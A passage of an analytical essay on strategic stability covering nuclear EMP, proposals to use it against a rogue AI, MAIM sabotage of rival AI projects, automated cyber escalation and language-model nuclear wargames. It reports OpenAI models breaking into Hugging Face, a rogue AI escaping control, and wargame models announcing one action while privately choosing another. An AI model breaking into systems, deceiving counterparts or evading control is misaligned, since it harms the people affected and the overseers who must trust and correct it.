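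Critics think the institute also underestimated the slow pulse. OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019), which presents the view of a task force of military and civilian specialists, cites Soviet data for a peak of 85 volts per kilometre, against about 35 in the institute's model. On a 200 km line, the Soviet figure gives 17,000 volts and the institute's gives about 7,000.

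Tests of ordinary electronics give mixed results. Stanley Jakubiak of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the 1999 Armed Services hearing that off-the-shelf equipment sometimes malfunctioned at 3,000 to 8,000 volts per metre, and that damage became probable above 20,000. Wood replied that the testers had left some of the equipment switched off or disconnected from its cables, which collect most of the energy. Gordon Soper, who had spent decades on the problem at the Pentagon, said that every time his colleagues put a system through an underground nuclear test, they found a fault they had missed.

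The evidence for a blackout over several states is much stronger than the evidence for Pry's death toll, which has no basis in the engineering studies. A regional blackout could still last much longer than usual. William Graham, a former presidential science adviser, pointed out at the Armed Services hearing that operators train for single failures, whereas a pulse could cause thousands at once. A president would not learn which estimate was right until some time after the burst.

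### An attack on infrastructure

American and Soviet war planners expected to open a nuclear war with high-altitude bursts. At the 1999 Armed Services hearing, Wood and Jakubiak agreed that this had been both countries' doctrine, and Graham said it matched his past experience. In the war games Wood knew, the Soviet side always started this way. The bursts would have disrupted American command before the main attack arrived. The EMP Commission says that Washington worried most during the Cold War about losing its ability to retaliate.

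China's intentions are less clear. Pry (2017), in *Foreign Views of Electromagnetic Pulse Attack*, concludes that Beijing probably has plans for such attacks on American forces and the United States itself. His evidence is mostly Chinese, Taiwanese and Japanese press articles from the 1990s and early 2000s, and some of it is weaker than he suggests. For example, a Shanghai newspaper article about disabling aircraft carriers describes pulse bombs but does not specify that they are nuclear. Pry also reports that the Chinese physicist He Zuoxiu discussed a nuclear pulse as an option against Taiwan. But the journalist raised the idea in the interview, and He Zuoxiu answered that a burst at 40 km would still harm people on the ground and that a much higher one would affect satellites.

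China has a good geographic reason not to detonate a nuclear weapon high above Taiwan. The electromagnetic pulse from a burst 75 km above Taipei would reach Shanghai, Hong Kong and Guangzhou, though it would be weaker there than in Taiwan. A burst over Nebraska would spare Chinese cities but would be a nuclear attack on the American homeland. Beijing could also black out American cities with AI-enabled cyberattacks, which it could aim more narrowly, stop if it wished, and deny.

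### A warning shot

A government could also use a burst to show that it meant to enforce a red line. Suppose China has declared that it will not tolerate strikes on its missile bases, and American aircraft bomb one. China might explode a warhead high above the Pacific, or above the United States, and announce that the next one will hit a base. Graham said at the 1999 hearing that such a demonstration would prove that a country had nuclear weapons and was ready to use them, but might make a strong American nuclear response less likely because nobody had died.

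However, the burst could destroy the assurance that the red line needs. Use the earlier figures, with a gain of 45 and a penalty of 100, but suppose Washington crossed the line because it put q at only 0.5. With r at 0.1, crossing added 40 to the expected penalty, which was less than the gain. The burst convinces Washington that China is serious, and q rises to 0.9. If r stays at 0.1, crossing now adds 80, and the bombing stops. But if the burst also persuades Washington that a bigger attack is coming whatever it does, r might rise to 0.5. Crossing would then add only 40 again, and the bombing would continue.

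The location of the burst affects r more than q. An explosion over empty ocean shows nearly as much resolve as one over Nebraska, and it leaves American leaders with working communications to receive China's demands. If it were high enough, it would still damage satellites, including those of countries not involved in the conflict.

### A last resort against a rogue AI

Some writers have suggested using nuclear bursts to destroy the computers on which a rogue AI runs. The most careful study of the idea is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, by Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND (Vermeer, 2025). Vermeer looks for measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice against an AI that has spread around the world, or is about to, and that threatens a catastrophe soon. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear burst is one of the few measures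 that could have a worldwide effect, but using it would make sense only under four assumptions.

1. The pulse would damage or disrupt enough of the electronics that the AI needs.
2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons and could deliver them to the right places.
3. The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity's ability to survive and fight back.
4. Other nuclear powers would be unlikely to respond with a massive nuclear attack.

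Nobody can check the assumption about damage without setting off a real burst. Buildings give some protection, and large data centres may give more than most. A metal-sided building without windows weakens the field about tenfold. That would cut 50,000 volts per metre to 5,000, a level at which Jakubiak's equipment sometimes malfunctioned but was not damaged, so the AI might need only a restart.

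The number of weapons depends on how strong a field the attacker wants. Vermeer considers a field of at least 75 per cent of the peak, or 37,500 volts per metre, which a single burst produces over only about 100,000 square kilometres. He estimates that covering the contiguous United States, an area of about 8 million square kilometres, would take 50 to 100 bursts; dividing the two areas gives 80. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The attacker would also have to wait for the air to recover between bursts, and nobody knows how long that would take.

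One burst could shut down the grid in several states, because power lines are far more exposed than computers inside buildings. A country therefore wouldn't need the 80 warheads in these figures to cause a blackout. Vermeer accepts that weaker fields would reduce that number. But an AI in a data centre with its own generators could keep running through a blackout, at least for a while, and people would have much more trouble coping.

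His third assumption has the same problem, because the attack would wreck the power, telephones and computers that people would need to deal with any part of the AI that survived. An AI with backup copies or shielded robots might recover before people did. If the authorities knew which data centres it was using, they could cut off the electricity instead. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, especially if the attack had to be worldwide. He also finds that neither shutting down the internet nor releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue one would be reliable, and concludes that governments should concentrate on prevention and joint planning.

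The fourth assumption is the weakest when applied to the United States and China. By the same arithmetic, covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres would take 96 bursts. China would see dozens of American missiles approaching while the United States told it that their target was a computer program.

### Why a burst would look like war

A warhead meant to explode 75 km above a city follows the same path as one meant to destroy the city. At the speed of an intercontinental missile, it passes through that height only about half a minute before it would hit the ground. For nearly all of its flight, the country under attack cannot tell which attack is coming. If China adopts launch on warning, its leaders will have to decide whether to fire their own missiles while the warhead is still in flight. They would not learn that it had killed nobody until after they had decided.

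A nuclear detonation above a country makes the situation harder to understand. It ionises the atmosphere and can disrupt radio signals for seconds to hours, depending on the frequency. It may also shut down the telephone network and destroy satellites. Officers who lose contact with a radar station would not immediately know whether the electromagnetic pulse had disabled it or a missile had hit it.

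A message from the attacker could clear this up, but an early message gives the victim time to prepare or even to strike first, and a late one may not get through. The victim also has little reason to believe it. If an American president told Beijing that only a single burst was planned, Beijing would know that a president who wanted it to wait while more missiles arrived would say the same. In the case of a rogue AI, the Chinese would first have to accept that the AI existed and was as dangerous as Washington said. In the exercise that Smith and colleagues ran, the American players themselves had trouble working out what was attacking them. Vermeer concludes that without credible signals of intent, such an attack would look "exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike".

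The victim's knowledge of military doctrine makes this worse. A Chinese general who has read about Cold War planning knows that the plans called for a high-altitude burst just before the main attack. Pry reports that Chinese analysts believe the United States has plans of this kind. If the burst were part of a campaign against a rogue AI, a second wave would in fact follow, because the attacker has to space out its explosions.

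In the model of the first-strike threshold, the burst changes both the victim's estimate of the chance of attack and its threshold for launching first. Suppose Beijing put the chance of a large American nuclear attack at 0.3 before the burst and had a threshold of 0.6. The burst raises its estimate to 0.5. It also makes Chinese leaders fear that they will soon lose contact with their own missiles, which lowers their threshold to 0.4, as in the earlier example of an intrusion that could cut a government off from its forces. Launching at once now looks better than waiting, which neither change would have caused alone.

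### When it might not

High-altitude nuclear explosions took place during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 without starting a war. Both superpowers continued their test series, and the Soviet Union set off one of its bursts on the day President Kennedy announced the blockade. Each country was testing over its own territory or the ocean, in a series the other already knew about. Those conditions would not apply to missiles heading for an adversary's country.

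A single missile is less frightening than a hundred. In January 1995, Russian radar operators saw one rocket rising off Norway and reportedly thought it might be an American submarine missile, perhaps one meant to blind Russia with an electromagnetic pulse before a larger attack. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on, but within minutes it became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had launched it to study the northern lights and had sent a notification weeks earlier, which had not reached the radar crew. The case supports both sides of the argument. Russian leaders had time to wait because only one rocket was in the air, but a pulse attack was among the first explanations considered. They would not have had the same reassurance after a nuclear burst over Moscow.

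The best argument for restraint is that the explosion itself need not kill anyone. Pence and Reynolds think a high-altitude burst is less provocative than a ground burst, which could kill millions and bring an equal or greater response. They add that a burst between 30 and 50 km would do less harm to satellites, including those that serve nuclear command. A high-altitude burst is surely the less provocative of the two, but it could still be very provocative. CSIS also accepts that the long loss of electricity would kill people indirectly, and the attacked country's leaders would have to choose a response before they knew how many.

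The pulse might also do less harm to the victim's armed forces than to its civilians. Jakubiak said that the United States had protected its missiles, submarines and bombers, along with the communications that control them, although Wood thought the protection was incomplete. A president who is confident that the nuclear forces still work can wait, as in a blackout at a missile base. Much less is public about how well China has protected its own command system. Pry cites Chinese reports of a laboratory that tests electronics against the pulse, but the existence of a laboratory doesn't show that the army has protected its equipment.

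Joint action would remove most of the danger that either country would mistake the other's launch for an attack. If Washington and Beijing agreed that a rogue AI left them no choice, each could explode its own warheads above its own territory, and neither would see missiles coming towards it. They would have to bring in Russia and other nuclear powers, which would also detect the launches, and the bursts would harm neighbouring countries that had not agreed to them. But two governments that trusted each other enough to do this could probably also agree to shut down their data centres and power stations, which would make the warheads much less necessary.

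### Lukin's threat and the no-first-use pledge

The best-known threat to use a high-altitude burst came from a Russian politician in spring 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia. Members of Congress met members of the Duma, Russia's lower house, in Vienna to seek a settlement. The Russian delegation included Vladimir Lukin, a former ambassador to Washington who chaired the Duma's foreign affairs committee.

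Roscoe Bartlett, a congressman who was there, described it five weeks later in the record of the House Committee on Small Business. According to Bartlett, Lukin complained that President Clinton was bombing Yugoslavia while saying it was not war, and asked whether Russia could drop an atomic bomb on America and say the same. Lukin then said that "if we really wanted to hurt you", Russia would launch a missile from the sea, where the Americans could not be sure whose it was, and detonate it at high altitude to "shut down your country for a month or two".

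The remark became more threatening as people retold it. In Bartlett's version, the earliest of three, it sounds more like an angry boast about what Russia could do than a threat. Curt Weldon, who led the American delegation, told the House Committee on Armed Services that October that Lukin had presented a pulse attack as a possible response if American policy did not change. By 2017 Pry was writing that Duma members had "explicitly" threatened the United States.

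Lukin's threat was useless as a red line because he did not say which act would bring the attack, and he had no authority over Russian missiles. The anonymity he boasted of would also have defeated the purpose, because a country that does not know who punished it cannot know what to stop doing. NATO went on bombing until June. His question about the atomic bomb is more revealing, since it makes sense only if everyone in the room assumed that a nuclear explosion over America would be war.

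China's no-first-use pledge also seems to rule out a nuclear burst above the United States, because it has no exception for explosions that kill nobody. Pry argues that Chinese military writers treat a nuclear electromagnetic pulse as information warfare, along with computer viruses, and that some foreign analysts regard it as a legitimate use of nuclear weapons. In 1996, a Chinese army newspaper did list nuclear weapons and their pulse among ways to attack information systems. But classifying a weapon as information warfare does not permit its first use, and no Chinese government statement makes such an exception to the pledge.

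Beijing regards Taiwan as its own territory and might claim that a nuclear detonation above the island was not a use of nuclear weapons against another state, although American ships and Japanese islands would lie within the burst's horizon. It might also describe a warning shot over the open Pacific as a test. China never joined the 1963 treaty that bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space. Neither argument would be likely to calm an American president who had just seen the missile launch.

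If the United States detonated a nuclear warhead above China, it would have used nuclear weapons first, and China's no-first-use pledge would no longer rule out a nuclear response. This would be true even if the target were a rogue AI and nobody died. The pledge would not require China to respond with only an electromagnetic pulse, so Beijing could retaliate against an American base or city without violating it.

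A government that wanted to deter such a detonation could declare that it would treat any nuclear explosion above its territory as a nuclear attack. A breach would be easy to see, but "above" is hard to define. Starfish Prime damaged equipment in Hawaii from 1,400 km away, so a red line that stopped at the border would not cover a burst at sea that blacked out the coast. A red line based on effects would cover that burst, but the victim would have to measure the damage before it knew whether anyone had crossed the line.

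## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects

Some strategists want a red line around a rival's work on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, though such work is much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion. They expect that a government might attack a rival's project if it believed the project was close to succeeding. The attack could range from tampering with a few files to firing missiles at a data centre.

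### Why a government might attack

A government might attack a rival's AI project because it expects the project to succeed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state with the only superintelligence could speed up all of its military research at once. It might learn to track every submarine and mobile launcher, or to stop every missile, which would make its rivals' nuclear deterrents worthless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports a sceptical reply from the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome a defender's countermeasures.

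A government might also attack a rival's project because it expects the project to go wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI, each doing research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and people could check very little of it. They think the developer would probably lose control. China would then have a reason to stop an American project even if it fully trusted American intentions. The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence for this worry, though the OpenAI models responsible were far from superintelligent.

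The United States once faced a similar choice about China's nuclear programme. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling it, and in 1963 they sounded out the Soviet Union, which showed no interest. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb that October. The United States held back even though China could not have struck American cities in return. American intelligence also misjudged the date of the test, estimating in August that it would probably not come until after the end of the year, although American satellites had photographed the test site.

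### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think that fear of sabotage could restrain both governments. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance has to expect its rivals to wreck the project before it is finished. They give an example of an escalation ladder with five steps.

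| Step | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reads developers' messages and spies on their phones and offices |
| Covert sabotage | Steals a model, quietly spoils its training or makes chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Attacks data centres or the power plants that supply them, or deletes code |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centres, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI |

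*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states discourage rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects. The paper argues that MAIM is already the default, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and neither government needs a treaty to do it, but that keeping it stable would take some work. It considers physical attacks probably unnecessary and recommends that governments prepare more cyberattacks so that leaders have options besides missiles.

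- Both governments should know the steps on the ladder and know that the other is willing to climb it, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.
- They should build large data centres far from cities.
- They should agree not to harden them against attack. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and a rival might strike before it was finished. The model here is the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.
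- They should be able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service, through inspections if possible. An AI inspector might examine the code and report only whether the project complied.
- They should keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small rogue states, which might not respond to threats.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes the arrangement as temporary. It is meant to hold off superintelligence for some years, until governments can verify what the others are doing.

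### Seeing the project in time

Satellites can find the largest data centres by their size and heat, but they can't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or design the next model. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than MAIM assumes. Even insiders' claims may not establish how far a project has progressed. In a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, described by Smith and colleagues, players had to judge whether the technical claims implied by a Chinese AI programme's timetable were true. They had the same trouble with an American company seeking government support.

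The faster AI progresses, the more a delay in detecting that progress matters. If a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI, makes progress ten times faster and Beijing needs three months to notice and confirm it, the American project will have made two and a half years of progress at the old rate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves time to act. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington research group IAPS, also argues that China would probably notice in time on that timeline, unless an unexpected breakthrough in algorithms caused a sudden jump.

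Critics also doubt that the red line is drawn at a workable point. The most systematic case is *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours halting work on superintelligence altogether. It points out that companies hand research over to AI gradually. If AI does 90 per cent of the work this year and 95 per cent the next, no single step clearly justifies an attack. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this handover may already be visible in the amount of AI engineering that coding agents do. A line drawn earlier would also cover ordinary products, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too.

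Inspections could help, but MIRI finds the plan for getting them circular. A government is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it can't tell when to carry out the threat. It might have to threaten something unrelated to the AI project instead, which is close to blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. They note that no one has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the US government has never said exactly how it would respond. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a blackout is obvious once it happens and a rival may have had no reason to attack the grid, whereas both governments have strong reasons to improve their AI. Hendrycks and Khoja add that early, mild sabotage can itself show a rival that it has crossed a line, but this only works if the rival recognises it as sabotage.

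### Stopping a project or slowing it

Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a saboteur who corrupts the training usually destroys only the work since the last good copy. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread across many buildings with different operators, who could switch off the power when they noticed an attack. In the exercises reported in the essay, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both projects continued more slowly.

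Suppose a project needs 12 months of work and each act of sabotage destroys three months of it. If the saboteur succeeds every six months, the project takes 18 months. If it succeeds every four months, the project takes three years. Such a delay might be enough for MAIM's purpose of buying time, but the attacker has to regain access repeatedly while the defenders learn from each attack. The attacker's sabotage also has to slow the rival's project more than the rival's sabotage slows the attacker's own.

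Missiles do more lasting damage than malware, but the attacker needs targets it can hit. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary on the proposal, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the vulnerable part of a rival's AI infrastructure is much smaller, because frontier development needs a few enormous data centres and a fragile supply of chips. Which view is right depends on what the rival is doing. Training a very large model is easier at a few big sites, but thousands of copies of an already trained AI researcher could run almost anywhere with suitable chips.

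MIRI would therefore move the red line back to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Chip factories and data centres are easier to see and destroy, but such a line would also hold up many harmless uses of AI.

### Keeping an attack limited

Covert sabotage has the best chance of staying limited, because the victim may never discover it. Training results are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, and Hendrycks and colleagues think this helps hide sabotage. It can also make an accidental failure look like sabotage. If an American training run failed during a crisis over Taiwan, the developer might suspect China when the real cause was a software bug.

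Replying to critics including Wildeford (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*), Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back whoever the saboteur might be. They are right about the developer's decision, but attribution still matters a great deal after the attack, when the victim decides whether to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might turn to war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Such a country might also sabotage an American data centre and leave Washington to blame Beijing.

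Overt attacks could easily disrupt more than AI projects. A power plant that supplies a data centre may also supply a town or a military base. Since 2022, the Pentagon has bought cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, so an attack on a commercial data centre could interrupt military work that the attacker knew nothing about.

A Chinese missile strike on the American mainland would be more dangerous still. American warning systems could not tell whether a long-range missile heading for a data centre in Texas carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead. American aircraft attacking Chinese data centres would create a similar problem. Beijing has encouraged companies to build data centres in the interior, including in Gansu and Inner Mongolia, which contain two of China's three new missile silo fields. The data centres are hundreds of kilometres from the silos, but Chinese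 radar operators would have little time to work out whether the aircraft were heading for the data centres or the silos. Moving data centres away from cities therefore reduces the danger to civilians but can bring the targets closer to nuclear forces.

The legal case for a strike is also weak. Rehman and colleagues call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor. However, training a model is not an armed attack under the UN Charter. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger.

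### Whether the threat deters

Rehman and colleagues doubt that a government would give up its AI project to avoid sabotage, because giving it up would leave the government about as badly off as having the project destroyed. For example, a government might value winning the race at 100, lose the 10 it had spent if a rival destroyed the project, and neither gain nor lose by stopping now. It should then continue unless the chance of sabotage is above 100/110, or about 91 per cent. If sabotage came with further punishment that raised the loss by 90, a chance above 50 per cent would be enough to make it stop.

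Deterrence by denial makes an act likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment makes it painful even if it succeeds. MIRI concludes that because sabotage probably can't deny a rival success, MAIM would need the punishments at the top of the escalation ladder, which are also the most likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend time and money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and it might choose safer methods if those were less likely to provoke an attack. If it hardened its data centres and refused to talk, others would at least know its intentions. But inferring intentions this way could be dangerous. A company might strengthen its security only because criminals kept breaking in, and under MAIM a rival government could take this as preparation for a bid for dominance.

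The threat could also push both sides to act sooner. The first to reach superintelligence might be able to block the other's attack, so each would have reason to hurry and to strike before it lost the chance. Rehman and colleagues foresee "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja think critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. That is fair about the fear itself, but MAIM also requires each government to keep ways of sabotaging the other's data centres, which adds the same pressure to use them early as hidden access to a power grid does.

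In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, later argued that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being able to strike first. Nuclear strategists wanted cities to be vulnerable and missiles to be safe. A data centre, like a city, is something its owner fears losing, but it may also be where the decisive weapon is being developed, so an attack on it could both punish and disarm the owner.

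For now, if China wrecked an American AI project, the United States would still have its missiles and hackers, and could wreck a Chinese project in return. This gives China some reason to hold back. That reason weakens as AI takes over more of the hacking, because an attack on the data centres would then also destroy part of the victim's ability to retaliate, unless it had copies of the AI running elsewhere.

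Mathematical models and games give some support to the pessimists. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, treats the race to build AI that matches people at most mental work (AGI) as a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both do. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike to the model makes the outcome less stable, while adding shared dangers, such as AI that escapes control, can make cooperation worthwhile. These results depend on the model's assumed payoffs, and real governments may value things differently.

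Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system, and the game's developers said this concern had grown over time. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider preventive war unlikely, but think a state is more likely to start a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining a monopoly. If so, the country in the lead may be more dangerous than the one behind, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on the fears of those who are behind, does little to restrain the leader.

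Two proposals from RAND would protect AI projects instead of keeping them vulnerable. Mazarr suggests that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI, while each hides, disperses and hardens its data centres and prepares its society for accidents and misuse. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Resilience removes much of the reward for striking first. But it would also protect a reckless project that other countries have good reason to stop, so it works best if superintelligence arrives slowly and its makers keep control of it.

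### How Chinese experts see the race

MAIM depends on Chinese leaders seeing superintelligence as a danger serious enough to fight over, and the published debate about it has been mostly American. Hendrycks and Khoja say only that one should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. Mazarr finds that most reports on official Chinese thinking suggest otherwise. Chinese experts expect a gradual competition, not a moment when their country suddenly falls fatally behind. They think that using AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and that China's freely available models may win it lasting influence abroad. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, likewise conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

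If this is right, Beijing currently has little reason to attack an American data centre. It might see an American threat to attack Chinese ones as another attempt to hold China back, like the restrictions on selling it advanced chips. But Chinese analysts do fear that American AI will help find China's nuclear launchers, even without superintelligence. A visible American breakthrough in tracking missiles or submarines could make them reconsider how gradual the competition is.

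### A known loss and a guess

In a nuclear crisis, both governments know roughly what they could lose. Hiroshima and hundreds of later tests showed what a warhead does, and neither government doubts that losing Shanghai or Los Angeles would be a disaster. There is no such agreement about how much a country would lose by falling behind in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the possible gap to that between the Conquistadors and the Aztecs, while Mazarr expects progress to come in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single advance lets one country dominate the other.

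The disagreement affects whether an attack seems worthwhile. Suppose a strike on a rival's project carries an expected loss of 20 for the attacker, mostly from the risk of war, and has an even chance of preventing a loss of 100. The strike is worthwhile only if the project would otherwise have more than a 40 per cent chance of causing that larger loss. An adviser who shares the Conquistador view might put that chance at 60 per cent, and one who agrees with Mazarr might put it at 5 per cent. The two could read the same intelligence reports and recommend opposite things, and new reports might not settle their disagreement, since it is about what AI will be able to do.

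This uncertainty might make leaders cautious. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, and they expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might risk war, as Kennedy did over the missiles in Cuba, if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. According to MIRI, uncertainty could also lead each side to assume the worst about the other.

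Nuclear rivals had time to develop a shared view of the danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One of them argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after Washington and Moscow knew they were both vulnerable, and that a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

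*Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) highlights a RAND finding that preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect it to arrive quickly and the first country's lead to last. MAIM needs leaders in both capitals to believe much the same thing, because a government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy won't be deterred from building it. Convincing them could therefore make an attack more likely, but otherwise they would first consider the question during a crisis.

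## Automated responses and AI advice in a crisis

Software can shape a crisis before leaders have met to discuss it. Automated cyber defences can respond to a suspected attack within seconds, which could start an exchange that nobody ordered. AI tools can also influence what officials believe is happening and what options they think they have, which may lead them to give worse orders.

### Two defence systems and a hijacked server

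An AI defence agent can block an address, disconnect a machine or reroute traffic without waiting for a person, which is useful against fast attackers. Hugging Face's own AI agents helped it detect the break-in by OpenAI's models, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. But Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* warns that blocking, rerouting and deception can have effects across borders, so escalation, traditionally a human decision, may now happen automatically.

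Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, criminals attack a company in Hawaii that handles supplies for the US Navy. They work through a hijacked server in Shanghai, which belongs to a shipping firm that also carries cargo for the Chinese military. Automated systems defend both companies. The details and times in the table are invented.

| Minute | What happens | What the other side sees | Where a person could interrupt |
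|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The criminals' attack reaches the company in Hawaii | Nothing | Nowhere, because nobody has noticed yet |
| 1 | The American system blocks all traffic from the shipping firm | The firm loses contact with its Pacific offices | An operator could narrow the block to one server |
| 4 | The American system probes the server to learn who controls it | An American intrusion into a Chinese military supplier | A rule could require approval before the system enters a foreign network |
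| 7 | The Chinese system disables the machine that sent the probe | A Chinese attack on American naval supplies | A Chinese officer could have to approve any action abroad |
| 10 | The American system searches other Chinese suppliers for the same attacker | Dozens of intrusions at once | A limit on the number of targets could force the system to stop and ask |
| 60 | Officials meet in both capitals | A log of attacks by the other country | The officials can halt both systems |

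Neither government started this exchange, and each step looks reasonable to the side that takes it. Each country's log is accurate in what it records, but it doesn't show that the other country's system was also defending itself.

The best place to pause the automated response for approval is before the probe at minute 4, the first action inside a foreign network. By then the block has already protected the company. Waiting might lose some evidence, since intruders erase their traces. But Volt Typhoon's sessions lasted about four hours on average, so a 20-minute delay would often leave time to trace the intruders.

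Approval would also slow every later move. Two systems that each take three minutes to respond can make 20 moves between them in an hour. If a person also takes 20 minutes to approve each move, they can make only two. Suppose each move has a 5 per cent chance of disrupting a network that serves nuclear forces. The chance that at least one move does so is about 64 per cent with 20 moves and 10 per cent with two.

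Defenders will not want to wait 20 minutes for permission to disconnect an infected machine. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a compromise in which agents contain threats by themselves but need a person's authorisation for irreversible or high-impact actions. This rule might not stop the exchange in the table, because a probe is easy to reverse and looks minor to people in Hawaii. The survey also finds few mechanisms for preventing escalation between agents that adapt to each other. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who founded the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense (2025) that automated cyberattacks should be at the top of the list when nuclear states discuss AI.

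Defenders may even have a reason to break into an adversary's network before anyone attacks them. CSET's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* points out that studying the network from inside may be the best way to prepare for an attack that uses machine learning. If the intruder could also learn how to defeat the adversary's own AI defences, the adversary might find the intrusion more threatening than ordinary spying, whatever the motive.

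Governments' past restraint after cyberattacks is more reassuring, but Just Security attributes part of it to human operators who calibrated their operations carefully. That part is weak evidence of how systems that act without them would behave. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that AI could help keep retaliation within cyberspace by making it easier to answer one cyberattack with another. It also suggests that governments might hand decisions to less capable AI agents because they are fast, and so cross a threshold by accident.

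In the example, nobody has died by minute 60, and officials who suspect a third party could still sort out the confusion. That would be much harder if one of the Chinese suppliers also served the nuclear forces.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Officials at such a meeting might ask an AI system what to do. In separate 2024 studies, Rivera et al. and Lamparth et al. found that language models tended to escalate in wargames. Two studies from 2026 build on that work.

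In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action and then privately chose one, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more violent one, and only that side was told it was an accident.

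At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, even when it was losing badly. The models did sometimes reduce the level of violence, but the mildest action they took was to return to the starting line, which made up about 7 per cent of their choices.

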